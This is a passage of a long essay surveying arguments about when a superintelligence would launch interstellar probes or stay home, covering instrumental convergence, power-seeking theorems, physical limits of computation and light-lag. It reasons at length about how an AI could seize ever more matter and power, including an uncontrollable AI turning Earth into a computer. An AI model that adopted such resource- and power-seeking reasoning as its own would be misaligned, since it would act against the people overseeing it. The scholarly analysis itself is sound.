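*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) connects the model to Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. Olson writes that even if alien species tend to renounce worldly gain, a carelessly designed superintelligence might expand by accident and become one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe. He also calculates how much space remains for a civilisation that sees another one starting to expand 3 billion light-years away and immediately does the same. By his formula, the latecomer gets 55% of the volume it would have had alone if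 both spread at 30% of light speed, and 6% if both spread at 90%. The first civilisation has a head start of more than 2.5 billion years in this example, so the result does not show that waiting a few thousand years would lose a civilisation much volume.

### Limited goals and impatient agents

An agent might use extra resources even if its goal seems to need hardly any. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. He argues that it could never be quite certain that it had made exactly 32 to the right specification. If it maximises expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability), it would use extra resources to check the clips again and again. Each check would help less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do.

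That last condition can easily fail. Suppose the agent already puts the chance that it is mistaken about its paperclips at one in a trillion. Further checks can improve its prospects by at most a trillionth. If launching the probe has even a one-in-a-billion chance of creating a machine that comes back and melts the clips, the expected loss is a thousand times the greatest possible gain, so the agent should not launch it.

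Bostrom's point about defence is a better reply. Even a modest goal needs protection, and an agent worried about its 32 paperclips might want matter from many stars to guard them. Whether it should go and get that matter depends little on the paperclips themselves and mainly on which dangers the agent faces and whether a launch would add to them.

Other agents might care so little about the distant future that expansion seems pointless. A probe travelling at 10% of light speed would take 42 years to reach Proxima Centauri. An agent that discounts future benefits by 1% a year would value a benefit that far away at about 66% of its full worth, and one a thousand years away at one part in 20,000. Bostrom points out that the same discount applies to the resources an agent spends. A probe that will leave in 100 million years is worth almost nothing to the agent today, but so are the resources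 needed to launch it then. When the time comes, the agent will face the same trade-off as it does now.

This works for short trips, which benefit the agent soon after it spends resources on them, but it works badly for Armstrong and Sandberg's project, in which the agent would wait millions or billions of years for the benefit. An agent with this discount rate might spread from star to star, but it would never aim at another galaxy.

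Discounting also gives an agent a reason to launch early. If a probe to the nearest star is worth sending at all, an agent that discounts the future by 1% a year loses 1% of the net gain with each year of delay. An agent that does not discount may want every star in the Galaxy and still be in no rush. Even the agent that discounts would probably start at home, though. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, an investment in solar collectors on Mercury grows several hundredfold in five years, while a probe to another star yields nothing until it arrives.

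### Recent criticism of the convergence argument

Philosophers have recently questioned whether convergence predicts behaviour at all. Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain things may help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the second doesn't follow from the first. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. His main argument is that neither the leading informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish a stronger claim, that artificial agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

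Thorstad's bank robbery example is a poor match for space travel, which is not his subject. A robbery harms someone, while a probe that mines a lifeless asteroid may harm nobody. A superintelligence with humane values might feel obliged to use the asteroid. It might also prefer to leave other planets untouched, or worry about life that its probes had failed to notice. Thorstad's point about degree applies better. Most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world. Similarly, a superintelligence could want the resources of a dozen stars without wanting those of a hundred billion.

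The theorems do not clearly favour an early launch either. Thorstad concentrates on one that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which treats power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. It is meant to show that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. But a superintelligence can launch a finished probe later, whereas it may be unable to recall one that has left. Unless delay closes off other options, an agent that wants to keep its options open has a reason to wait.

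Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence argument. He models an agent's situation as a decision tree, with branches for its choices and for chance events. Since nobody knows the agent's final goals, he treats them as drawn at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with randomly drawn goals would more likely than not have reason to pursue it. Tarsney concludes that power meets this test under several definitions of power.

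He also proves that no convergent goal, including power, is enough to rank every pair of options. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, it is at least as good for any final goal. But launching now and developing the home system first each leave open some futures that the other closes off. With an early launch, the superintelligence could settle the nearest stars within a century. If it developed the home system first, it could send better probes from a safer home. The choice therefore depends on what the superintelligence wants and which dangers it expects.

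An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares is more relevant here. Their agent divides its resources among separate regions, much as a superintelligence might divide its efforts among stars. Tarsney objects that the result depends on particular rules about how the regions change and how resources produce more resources. J. Dmitri Gallow, who also uses decision theory to test the convergence thesis, is more sceptical. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts some goals as convergent, but not power-seeking.

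Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. A superintelligence that already controls its home system and has no rivals is such an agent, so his result makes it more likely that the superintelligence would eventually take resources beyond its own star. But if no one else can take those resources first, it can get them whether it leaves now or later.

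## Staying home until intelligence per unit of matter is as high as possible

A superintelligence that can collect distant matter now or later could use the delay to protect itself. It might fear that its first probe would attract an enemy it could not defeat, or trigger a danger it had not foreseen. So it might stay home, rebuild its planets and asteroids into ever better computers, and leave only when it could get no more intelligence out of each kilogram.

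### The precautionary argument

The case for this plan needs four premises.

1. Dangers beyond the home system may exceed what the superintelligence can handle at present.
2. Greater intelligence helps against dangers that it has not yet identified. A radiation shield is useless against a hostile message, but a better mind might cope with either.
3. Matter at home can become far more capable than it is now, so the superintelligence can grow more intelligent without leaving.
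4. Leaving can wait, because the stars will still be there.

These premises do not determine when the superintelligence should stop preparing, and they are partly in tension, because a rival dangerous enough to justify waiting may also take the nearest stars in the meantime. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that stay where they are until disturbed, such as dormant weapons or an old civilisation that ignores neighbours who keep to themselves.

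The forum post *Prediction* comes closest to making this argument. It predicts that any uncontrollable AI will turn the Earth into a giant computer, and gives the example of an AI that wants to make as many squiggles as possible, where squiggles stand for any pointless goal. The AI could cover the Earth with squiggles using existing technology. But it would do better to make itself more intelligent first, because it might then find a way to reach far more matter, and because another superintelligence, on Earth or in space, might otherwise outwit it. According to the post, the same holds for any goal without a deadline.

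The post explains why an AI would put off making squiggles, but not why it would put off leaving. An AI that wanted more computing power could get it from other stars as well as from the Earth, and the author never says it should keep away from them. The post also isn't about computation per kilogram. In a contest with a rival, total computing power matters, and a huge, crude computer may beat a small, excellent one. The post supports staying home only if one adds the premise that launching is itself dangerous.

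One commenter objected that the AI might discount the future too heavily to wait. The author replied that the visible universe is worth so much more than the Earth that some delay would be worthwhile even at a high discount rate. If the visible universe contains roughly 10^52 kilograms of matter, it outweighs the Earth by a factor of about 2 × 10^27, but discounting at 1% a year cancels that advantage after about 6,300 years. A probe could not reach the far side of the Galaxy in that time. Waiting millions of years therefore makes sense only for an agent that barely discounts the future.

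The inventor Ray Kurzweil describes a similar sequence with a different motive in *The Intelligent Universe* (2002). He distinguishes growing in, which means computing with finer pieces of matter, from growing out, which means using more matter. The computer industry does both by shrinking its transistors and making more chips each year. Kurzweil expects growing in to meet a barrier at scales smaller than the atom, after which most growth has to go outward. He expects intelligence to saturate the solar system some time in the 22nd century and then expand into the rest of the universe. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he writes that once we reach the limits of matter and energy here, we will have "no choice but to expand outward".

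In Kurzweil's account, the home system fills up first because computing power grows so quickly, by at least a factor of a thousand every decade according to Edge's transcript. He does not say that leaving early would be dangerous. He extends the growth trend until the matter runs out, without asking how fast anyone could take planets apart. Pulling Jupiter apart against its own gravity would take at least 2 × 10^36 joules, or all of the Sun's light for about 170 years. He also considers devoting a twentieth of 1% of the solar system's matter to computing, which by his own figures is about six times as much as all the matter outside the Sun that isn't hydrogen or helium.

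On a blunter view, expansion itself is a losing strategy, because a young superintelligence that spreads may run into one that is billions of years older. This is a reason never to leave, rather than to leave later, because even after the younger one had waited a million years, the older one would still be billions of years ahead.

Waiting can help a superintelligence if technology has a ceiling, as Olson assumes. Once the superintelligence reaches that ceiling, no older rival can get more out of a kilogram of matter than it can. This is the best reason to aim for the physical maximum, but it assumes that the superintelligence can tell what that maximum is.

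### Measuring intelligence density

In *Xenopsychology*, an article about the minds of possible aliens, Freitas (1984) proposed a scale called the sentience quotient. It divides the number of bits a brain processes each second by the brain's mass in kilograms, then takes the base-10 logarithm of the result. A human neuron weighs about 10^-10 kilograms and processes at least 1,000 bits per second. That makes 10^13 bits per second per kilogram, or a sentience quotient of +13.

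Each point on the scale is a factor of ten. Freitas gives the Venus flytrap about +1, an Apple II computer +5 and the Cray I supercomputer about +9. He puts the highest possible score at +50 and the lowest at -70, for a single neuron with the mass of the universe that takes the age of the universe to process one bit.

The score depends heavily on what one counts. Freitas's book *Xenology*, first circulated as a manuscript in 1979, estimates that a 70-kilogram person has at least 10^12 bits a second of nerve activity. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (Reilly and Lloyd, 2025) counts every chemical bond the body makes or breaks as an operation, and arrives at 10^20 to 10^22 a second. The two counts differ by a factor of at least 100 million. The *Singularity is Near Epilogue* gives Kurzweil's estimate for the brain alone, which falls between them at 10^16 to 10^19 calculations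 a second.

The energy a current AI chip uses gives a rough upper estimate of how many operations it can perform per kilogram each second. Reilly and Lloyd say that a 5-nanometre transistor dissipates about 10^-16 joules per logical operation. A chip that drew 1,000 watts and spent it all on these operations would perform 10^19 a second. If the chip and its immediate cooling weighed two kilograms, that would be 5 × 10^18 a second per kilogram. Manufacturers advertise much smaller numbers, a few times 10^15 a second for 16-bit arithmetic, because a single multiplication takes thousands of logical operations.

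### The limit for one kilogram

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculates how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run. To flip a bit, a physical system has to change into a state clearly distinguishable from its current one. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest level needs at least πħ/2E seconds to do this, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. Dividing the computer into parts that work in parallel does not raise the total, because a part with half the energy runs at half the speed.

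A kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10^16 joules of energy (E = mc²). If all of this energy went into computing, the kilogram would perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second.

Freitas took his maximum of +50 from an earlier argument by Hans Bremermann. Lloyd notes that critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the uncertainty principle, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, also describes his treatment as largely disputed. Bremermann's number has held up better than his reasoning, since Lloyd's limit is exactly four times the one Freitas quotes, a small difference on a logarithmic scale.

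No solid object could run at this speed. In an ordinary laptop, nearly all of the energy is in the mass of the particles, where it does no computing. To use it, the machine would have to turn its matter into radiation, and a litre containing 9 × 10^16 joules of radiation would be at about 590 million degrees. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion. The energy equals that of 21 million tonnes of TNT, and the pressure would be about 300 trillion times atmospheric pressure. The superintelligence would have to contain this plasma and control every bit in it.

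Lloyd also describes a much less extreme machine. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit and flipped it 10^15 times a second, the kilogram would perform 10^40 operations a second. That is 54 billion times slower than the plasma, but 2 × 10^21 times faster than the AI chip.

Kurzweil reports two larger designs by Anders Sandberg. Zeus is a body of diamond-like carbon with 1.8 times the mass of the Earth, and Uranos is a set of nested shells around the Sun that uses about 10^24 kilograms. The table compares their speed per unit of mass with that of the other examples.

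| Machine | Per second per kilogram | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Venus flytrap (Freitas) | 10 to 100 | Bits |
| Cray I (Freitas) | 10^9 | Bits |
| Human neuron (Freitas) | 10^13 | Bits |
| Human brain (Kurzweil) | 10^16 to 10^19 | Calculations |
| AI chip drawing 1,000 watts | 5 × 10^18 | Transistor operations |
| Uranos | 10^27 | Calculations |
| Zeus | 10^36 | Calculations |
| Ordinary matter (Lloyd) | 10^40 | Bit flips |
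| Plasma at the limit (Lloyd) | 5.4 × 10^50 | Bit flips |

The brain and the AI chip are too close to rank, given that their units differ. But both are so far from the last rows that the choice of unit hardly matters for that comparison. So the premise that matter near home can become far more capable seems safe.

### Why operations are not intelligence

A litre of plasma at 590 million degrees changes state at an enormous rate without thinking. Kurzweil makes a similar point about rocks, whose particles interact constantly but almost entirely at random. Freitas warns that a badly programmed brain with a high sentience quotient could still be very stupid.

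A better program can improve a computer more than better hardware can. For example, a computer looking for one name in an alphabetical list of a trillion needs 500 billion comparisons on average if it reads down from the top. It needs only about 40 if it checks the middle name, discards the half that cannot contain the right one, and repeats this with the remaining half. The second method speeds up the search as much as making the computer 12 billion times faster would, and it takes no extra matter.

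Computers that run at the same speed can also differ enormously in memory. Lloyd estimates that the litre of plasma could store 2 × 10^31 bits. Compressed into a black hole, the same kilogram would in theory perform just as many operations a second, but it would hold only 4 × 10^16 bits (about 5,000 terabytes) and evaporate after roughly 10^-19 seconds. Whether anyone could use a black hole as a computer is an open question. Reading a large memory can also be slow. A computer that read 10^23 bits one after another, at a trillion a second, would need more than 3,000 years to read them all once.

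Kurzweil's figures for Uranos show how uncertain such designs are. He gives it about 10^52 bits of storage, or hundreds of bits per atom, while Lloyd's machine of ordinary matter stores one bit per atom.

Heat is a bigger obstacle than memory. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, because the erased information ends up in the random motion of molecules. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, about 1/35,000 of what the transistor in Reilly and Lloyd's example dissipates. The minimum falls with the temperature, which is why a patient agent might prefer to compute in a colder universe. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the Sun's output could power 1.3 × 10^47 operations a second. Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram is about 4,000 times higher.

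A computer can avoid most of this heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, which erase no information. But every real machine makes errors, and correcting them produces heat even if the computation does not. According to Reilly and Lloyd, an operation that goes wrong with a small probability ε adds about ε log(1/ε) bits of disorder, which the machine has to get rid of.

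This makes even Lloyd's less extreme machine hard to cool. If it made one error in ten billion operations, it would have to erase about 3.5 × 10^31 bits a second and shed about 100 billion watts of heat. A radiator at room temperature would need an area of about 200 square kilometres to do that. Even at only a gram per square metre, the radiator would weigh about 200 tonnes, and the whole machine would perform about 5 × 10^34 operations a second per kilogram instead of 10^40.

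Lloyd calculates that the plasma could also tolerate no more than about one error in ten billion operations. At that rate, it would take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun produces, so a superintelligence could not keep one kilogram running even with the entire output of a star like the Sun. Much lower error rates would reduce the power needed, and Sandberg's Zeus depends on them. By Kurzweil's account, Zeus performs 10^61 operations a second at its peak and can erase at most 2.6 × 10^32 bits, or one bit for every 4 × 10^28 operations.

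A superintelligence powered by sunlight would therefore probably run short of power and cooling long before it ran short of matter. It might get the most thinking done by turning only a small part of its planets into computers. In that case, raising the intelligence of every kilogram would be the wrong goal, even for an agent that cared only about thinking.

Distance inside the computer also causes delay. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross Lloyd's plasma, which is ten centimetres wide, and each bit can flip nearly ten billion times in that period. Packing the parts closer together shortens this delay but makes cooling harder. A commenter on *Prediction* points out that a solid sphere is the worst shape for a computer, because it has the least surface for its volume, and suggests putting the machines in orbit around the Sun. The author replied that only the Earth's surface would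 become a computer, perhaps powered by the planet's internal heat. However, the Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the Sun as from its interior.

Computers in orbit would stay cool, but a message takes more than eight hours to travel across Neptune's orbit. A mind spread over that distance would have to let its parts act on their own for hours at a time. It would face a mild version of the problem of supervising distant probes even before launching any.

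### Can it know that it has reached the maximum?

After a thousand years of improvements, the superintelligence may find no way to make its computers any better, but it still couldn't be sure that no further improvement was possible.

Lloyd's formula would not settle the matter, because Jordan (2017) shows in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* that energy alone does not limit the speed of a computation. He describes a quantum computer whose state covers many steps of a calculation at once, like a broad wave moving along a line. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for each change between clearly distinguishable states, but this computer passes through only about three such states by the time the wave reaches the end, however many steps the calculation contains. One change can therefore cover millions of steps.

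Jordan concludes that a limit on computing speed needs further assumptions, such as how tightly engineers can pack information and how fast signals travel. His basic design uses a separate quantum bit for each step of its clock, so long calculations take a lot of hardware. He does not show that a kilogram could beat Lloyd's figure. But a superintelligence that had reached that figure would have to prove the extra assumptions before concluding that the figure was the maximum.

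Kurzweil's reasoning would keep a superintelligence at home even longer. He argues that a civilisation able to get 10^42 calculations a second from each kilogram would probably work out how to get 10^43, then 10^44 and so on, and that the same argument applies at every step. Nothing in the argument sets a limit at 10^50. A superintelligence that reasoned this way and had resolved not to leave until it reached the maximum would never leave.

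Programs are even harder to judge than hardware, because no general procedure can prove that a program is the best possible one for its task. In practice, the superintelligence could stop looking for improvements once they became rare, but it would still need a reason to think that it was safe by then.

### Why the maximum need not be safe

A superintelligence that matches an older rival's intelligence per unit of matter can still be weaker, because the rival may have more matter and energy. A rival that holds a thousand similar star systems has about a thousand times as much matter and sunlight. Once the superintelligence has fully developed its home system, it can catch up only by expanding, so its fear of the rival becomes a reason to leave.

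Extra intelligence may also add little safety. Freitas argues in *Xenology* that it is always better to be smarter, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. In a review of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, he asks whether a supercomputer might be to a human what an elephant is to a mouse.

Davis's doubt is clearest in a contest where each additional move of planning doubles the computation required. Replacing Lloyd's ordinary matter with his plasma makes the computer 54 billion times faster, which lets it plan 36 moves further ahead. If it already plans 100 moves ahead, the improvement may not matter much, but it may decide the contest if the enemy plans 120.

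Another commenter on *Prediction* argues that the usefulness of intelligence has a limit, since even a perfect chess player loses if it starts with too few pieces. The author replies that some tasks, such as predicting the future, keep benefiting from more computing power. Both can be right, because a superintelligence may keep getting better at predicting an attack but still lack the ships or shields to stop it, and it would need matter to build them.

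A commenter warned that adding computers also raises the chance that some part malfunctions and revolts. The author suggested building spare capacity and double-checking everything. This may work well against random faults, but it is probably less effective against a flaw that the checkers share with the machines they check, especially when radio signals take hours to travel between them.

### When another year is no longer worth it

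*Prediction* argues that the AI should keep improving itself until further improvement would reduce its chance of making the maximum number of squiggles in the time left. This stopping rule does not mention a physical maximum. Because the AI can never be completely certain that no rival exists, *Prediction* suggests that this point could be millions or even billions of years away.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify such a long wait. The superintelligence has to compare how much risk it removes by staying home another year with how much it loses by waiting. In an invented example, the chance that a launch ends in total disaster is 10% after one year of preparation, 1% after ten years, 0.1% after a hundred and so on. Each year of delay reduces what the superintelligence could ever achieve by one ten-billionth, as it did for the pi calculator that could use a star for 10 billion years.

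| Years at home | Chance of disaster | Share lost to delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 32,000 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 310,000 | About 1 in 160,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

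The best time to leave is after about 32,000 years, even if the home system has not reached its physical maximum by then. If it reaches that maximum sooner and the risk stops falling, the superintelligence should leave at that point.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten times as much preparation only halved the chance of disaster, the best wait would be about 3 million years, and the remaining chance would still be about 1 in 900. Slow progress lengthens the wait in this case because so much risk is left to remove. But a risk that preparation cannot reduce should not affect the departure date, however frightening it is. The precautionary argument therefore holds only if the dangers are serious and more thinking at home would reduce them.

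The time needed for the full plan depends on which matter counts as home. Rebuilding the planets might take centuries or millennia. The Sun contains more than 99% of the system's mass, and Kurzweil calls it "ultimately fair game". Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take at least as much energy as it emits in nearly 20 million years, and would end the sunlight that powers the computers. A superintelligence that waited to rebuild all of this matter, including the Sun, would stay home at least 600 times as long as is best in the first example.

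### Bostrom's much lower threshold

Bostrom sets a far lower bar for a patient agent. His wise singleton sustainability threshold is the level of capability at which a wise singleton could take over much of the accessible universe. According to *Superintelligence 8*, human intelligence would be enough to pass it, and so would some sets of skills that are strong in only a few narrow areas.

A kilogram of matter computing at Lloyd's limit would perform over 10^31 times as many operations a second as a human brain, even on Kurzweil's highest estimate for the brain. If Bostrom is right, an agent can pass the threshold with computers that fall far short of what physics allows.

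An agent can pass the threshold before it is ready to launch. Bostrom thinks humans are intelligent enough to pass it, for example, but they can't yet send a working probe to another star. An agent that has passed it can acquire whatever else it needs, including better probes, as long as it is patient and avoids destroying itself. It may still have good reasons to spend a long time at home first, but it can succeed without maximizing the intelligence it gets from each kilogram of matter.

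Bostrom's definition excludes opponents, though, and the possibility of an unknown opponent is much of the reason for caution. A superintelligence that mainly fears radiation, faulty probes or its own mistakes can use the threshold as some reassurance and leave once its preparations have dealt with those risks. One that fears an older civilisation can't, because it doesn't know how capable the enemy is and so can't know how much capability it needs. Even reaching the physical maximum of intelligence per unit of matter wouldn't show that it was safe, since the enemy may have reached the same maximum around a million stars.

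## Staying home for good

Several writers think that an advanced mind would stop wanting to leave home. It might find everything it needed in denser computers, or conclude that other stars were too far away to be useful. More security would not change its plans, because danger was not its main reason for staying. A superintelligence that still wanted to leave might also stay forever if it waited until it could prove it was safe.

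### Inward to a black hole

In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), John Smart proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation does its thinking with less and less space, time, energy and matter, until it ends up permanently in something like a black hole. He thinks civilisations, like identical twins, differ in countless small ways but pass through the same stages of development. He would consider one that stayed in ordinary space a developmental failure, and he expects such failures to be very rare.

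Smart and Kurzweil both expect computing to become denser. Smart sees this as the end point of a civilisation's development, but Kurzweil thinks civilisations will spread outward once they reach the limit.

His argument combines well-tested physics with guesses. Two of the uses he suggests for black holes, travelling forward in time and harvesting energy, rest on standard theory. Reiss and Feng (2025) explain this theory in detail in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*. Time passes more slowly near a heavy object, so the far future would seem to arrive sooner for a mind beside a black hole. A spinning black hole also stores energy in its rotation, in principle up to 29% of its mass.

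| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Computers can become far denser than they are now | Well supported |
| Time slows near a black hole | Established: physicists have measured the slowing caused by the Earth's gravity over a few millimetres of height |
| A spinning black hole can supply energy | Follows from general relativity, but nobody has done it |
| A black hole is an ideal computer | Conjecture |
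| Civilisations meet and merge through black holes | Conjecture |
| Black holes help universes to reproduce | Conjecture |
| Every advanced civilisation ends up in one | Conjecture |

Even the established physics does not clearly favour Smart's conclusion. By the standard formula, a clock hovering 1% outside a black hole's horizon runs at a tenth of the normal rate. A computer there would do only a tenth as much computation per year of outside time, which fits poorly with a trend towards faster computing.

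The superintelligence would also need a black hole. The Sun is too light to collapse into one by itself and would have to be compressed to a radius of 3 kilometres. Reiss and Feng quote an estimate of one stellar black hole per 100,000 cubic light-years near the Sun, which would put the nearest one roughly 30 light-years away. A mind following Smart's path might therefore have to make an interstellar journey.

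The comparison with biology is the weakest part of Smart's argument. Embryos develop reliably because natural selection has acted on a very large number of earlier embryos. Smart accepts that his analogy needs something similar, and in a 2021 restatement he suggests that our universe may itself be a product of reproduction and selection. But astronomers have only one universe to observe, and they have never seen a civilisation develop from start to finish. Smart leaves the proof to "some future network science".

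He does address why a civilisation would not send a few probes before it disappeared. A probe carrying knowledge might make the civilisations that found it more alike, and he thinks advanced minds may consider this wrong. That is a reason to keep away from inhabited planets, but it does not rule out a silent probe that lands on a lifeless comet.

### Empires and city-states

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković contrasts two kinds of advanced civilisation: an "empire-state", which keeps taking over more space, and a "city-state", which stays compact and tries to make the best use of what it has, above all for computing. A city-state might fetch material from neighbouring systems, but it would not settle the Galaxy. Ćirković argues that growth beyond a certain size makes a civilisation less efficient, because messages take longer to arrive, links carry too little data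 and noise interferes with signals.

He defines his advanced civilisations as immune to nearly every danger except one that destroys the universe. They are therefore already secure by any reasonable standard, yet he still expects most of them to stay compact.

Ćirković's main reason is that they would lose the motive to expand. Humans spread across the Earth partly because natural selection favours creatures that fill the available space and leave many descendants. Machines and uploaded minds have no genes to pass on. He finds it inconsistent to explain human expansion by biology and then expect minds without biology to expand too. The astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio made a related suggestion about AI in 2024. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, a forum post, objects that an AI aggressive enough to destroy its makers would probably have some interest in expanding, but this objection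 doesn't apply to an AI that got on well with its makers.

Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is a better reply because it does not depend on biology. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has a use for other stars even though it has no genes to pass on. Natural selection could also start again among self-replicating probes. If some copied themselves slightly more readily than others, their descendants would eventually outnumber the rest.

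Ćirković's point about efficiency depends on what the civilisation is trying to maximise. Suppose the home system does 100 units of useful work a year, and an equally large installation at another star loses half its capacity to delays and duplicated effort. Together they do 150 units, but their average efficiency falls from 100% to 75%. A mind that wanted to get more work done would build the second installation, but one that valued efficiency for its own sake would not.

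He also argues that colonisation could destroy alien ecosystems, lead to wars, and create forces that a tyrant could use against the civilisation's own citizens. Because of the first risk, NASA changed the final course of its Galileo spacecraft so that it could not contaminate Jupiter's moon Europa. These are good reasons not to seize inhabited systems. They are weaker for a singleton considering a lifeless, unclaimed system, although distant forces could still turn against the singleton.

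Ćirković is probably right that a civilisation could stay home after its star dies, but not for the reason he gives. Fusion turns less than 1% of a star's mass into energy, and he says the gravity of a burnt-out star offers at least ten times as much. This is true of neutron stars and black holes, but the Sun will leave a white dwarf. A kilogram dropped onto a white dwarf would release roughly 0.01% of its mass as energy, while fusing a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 0.7%. The superintelligence would do better to take the Sun apart and fuse its hydrogen gradually, which could supply the Sun's present output for more than 70 billion years.

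Ćirković still expects his city-states to watch the Galaxy closely with large telescopes and miniature interstellar probes, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. In *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), he describes a related scenario by Haqq-Misra and Baum, in which the resources needed to sustain an interstellar civilisation keep it compact, though it might still expand far more slowly than the usual models assume. Ćirković rejects empire-building, but a superintelligence could agree with him and still launch its first probe immediately.

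### Eight million years for a reply

Light lag may be a stronger reason to stay home for a machine than for a human, because a machine can think much faster. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, by the engineer Keith Henson, and the forum post *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence* both describe a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human brain. It would experience a year of thought in about 30 seconds. Sending a message to an installation 4 light-years away and getting a reply would take 8 years, which the mind would experience as 8 million years.

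| Reply from | Time for the signal | Wait for a mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 1.5 days |
| The Moon | 2.6 seconds | 1 month |
| The far side of the Earth's orbit | 33 minutes | 63 years |
| A star 4 light-years away | 8 years | 8 million years |

Henson puts the wait for a reply from the far side of the Earth's orbit at 2,169 years, about 34 times too long, but his conclusion doesn't depend on that figure. If people whose minds run a million times faster than ours want to talk with no more than two seconds' delay as they experience it, their community has to fit into a sphere 300 metres across. He estimates it could hold 28 million minds, each in a computer the size of a coffee cup, and he would put it in the deep ocean to keep it cool. He no longer thinks surrounding a star with computers is practical. On this view, the community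 would have no use for another star, because even the other side of its own planet would be too far away.

But a distant computer could be used for long calculations as well as conversation. Suppose a calculation would take the home system 100 years and can be divided into independent parts, and an equally powerful installation already exists 4 light-years away. Sending the installation its share of the work and getting the results back takes 8 years. If home works for 54 years and the installation for 46, they finish in 54 years instead of 100. The installation cannot speed up any job that home could finish within 8 years.

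Faster thinking does not change these figures, because they are in calendar years. But it lets the home system settle more questions in 8 years, so fewer are worth sending away. A distant installation is therefore of little use for advice, though it is still useful for very large jobs. If the work has value where it is done, as it does for an agent that wants more decimals of pi or more happy lives, the results need not be sent home.

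The forum post also makes an economic argument. Its author thinks that resources spent on a starship would do more good if they went into better chips, and that this difference grows as minds become faster. He expects civilisation to develop "inwards, not outwards". A reader replied that inward development soon reaches physical limits, and that a civilisation reaches the limits of its resources much sooner if it won't collect any from other stars. Once chips stop improving, a starship no longer competes with them for investment, so the economic argument is only a reason to wait.

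A fast mind would not necessarily be impatient. Another reader suggests that its concern for the future would depend on how long it expects to live and how far ahead it can predict, not on how much thinking it does in a day. Discounting the future by subjective time would have strange effects. In the post's example, engineers build a new generation of hardware in eight hours, which a mind running a million times faster than a human would experience as about 900 years. If it discounted the future by 1% for each of those years, the new hardware would be worth only about a ten-thousandth of its full value, so the mind would not wait for better chips either.

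### Slowing down instead

A civilisation could also shorten the wait by slowing time for those who stay behind. Reiss and Feng propose moving the whole civilisation to where time passes more slowly than in the rest of the Galaxy, so that travellers and those they leave behind age at similar rates. In one version, the civilisation orbits the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, close to the distance at which light can circle it. Human bodies could tolerate an orbit where time passes about 100 times more slowly than it does far from the black hole. About a million stars lie within 100 light-years of the black hole, so the civilisation would have plenty of places to visit.

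In a second version, everyone lives on ships that fly between meeting points about 20,000 light-years apart. Each ship accelerates at about Earth gravity for half the journey and brakes for the other half. At top speed, its clocks run 10,000 times slower than clocks at rest in the Galaxy. The journey takes about 20 years on board, and a traveller could cross the whole Galaxy in a century of ship time. Propelling one ship with the mass of a kilometre-wide asteroid would take on the order of 10^22 watts, about a billion times what humanity uses now. A civilisation that captured all of the Sun's light could power more than ten thousand such ships.

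A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience eight years of outside time as 8 million years. In orbit around the black hole, it would experience only 80,000 years, and on the ships, whose clocks run about a thousand times slow on average, about 8,000.

A computer could shorten the wait it experiences much more easily, by lowering its clock speed. If it switched itself off until the reply arrived, it would not experience the eight years at all. Reiss and Feng designed their civilisation for living bodies with limited lifespans and left artificial minds for later work. Their physics shows that people could cope with galactic distances, but a superintelligence would not need their method.

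Slowing down means thinking less, which may matter a great deal to a mind that values thought. But the mind can pause just the part that needs the reply and let the rest carry on. It would want to keep some part awake to watch for trouble. Reiss and Feng point out that on a ship at top speed, the 10,000 years in which humans went from hunting and gathering to launching Voyager would pass in about one year. A computer that slept through the same period would be just as unprepared for the changes.

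### When another star adds little

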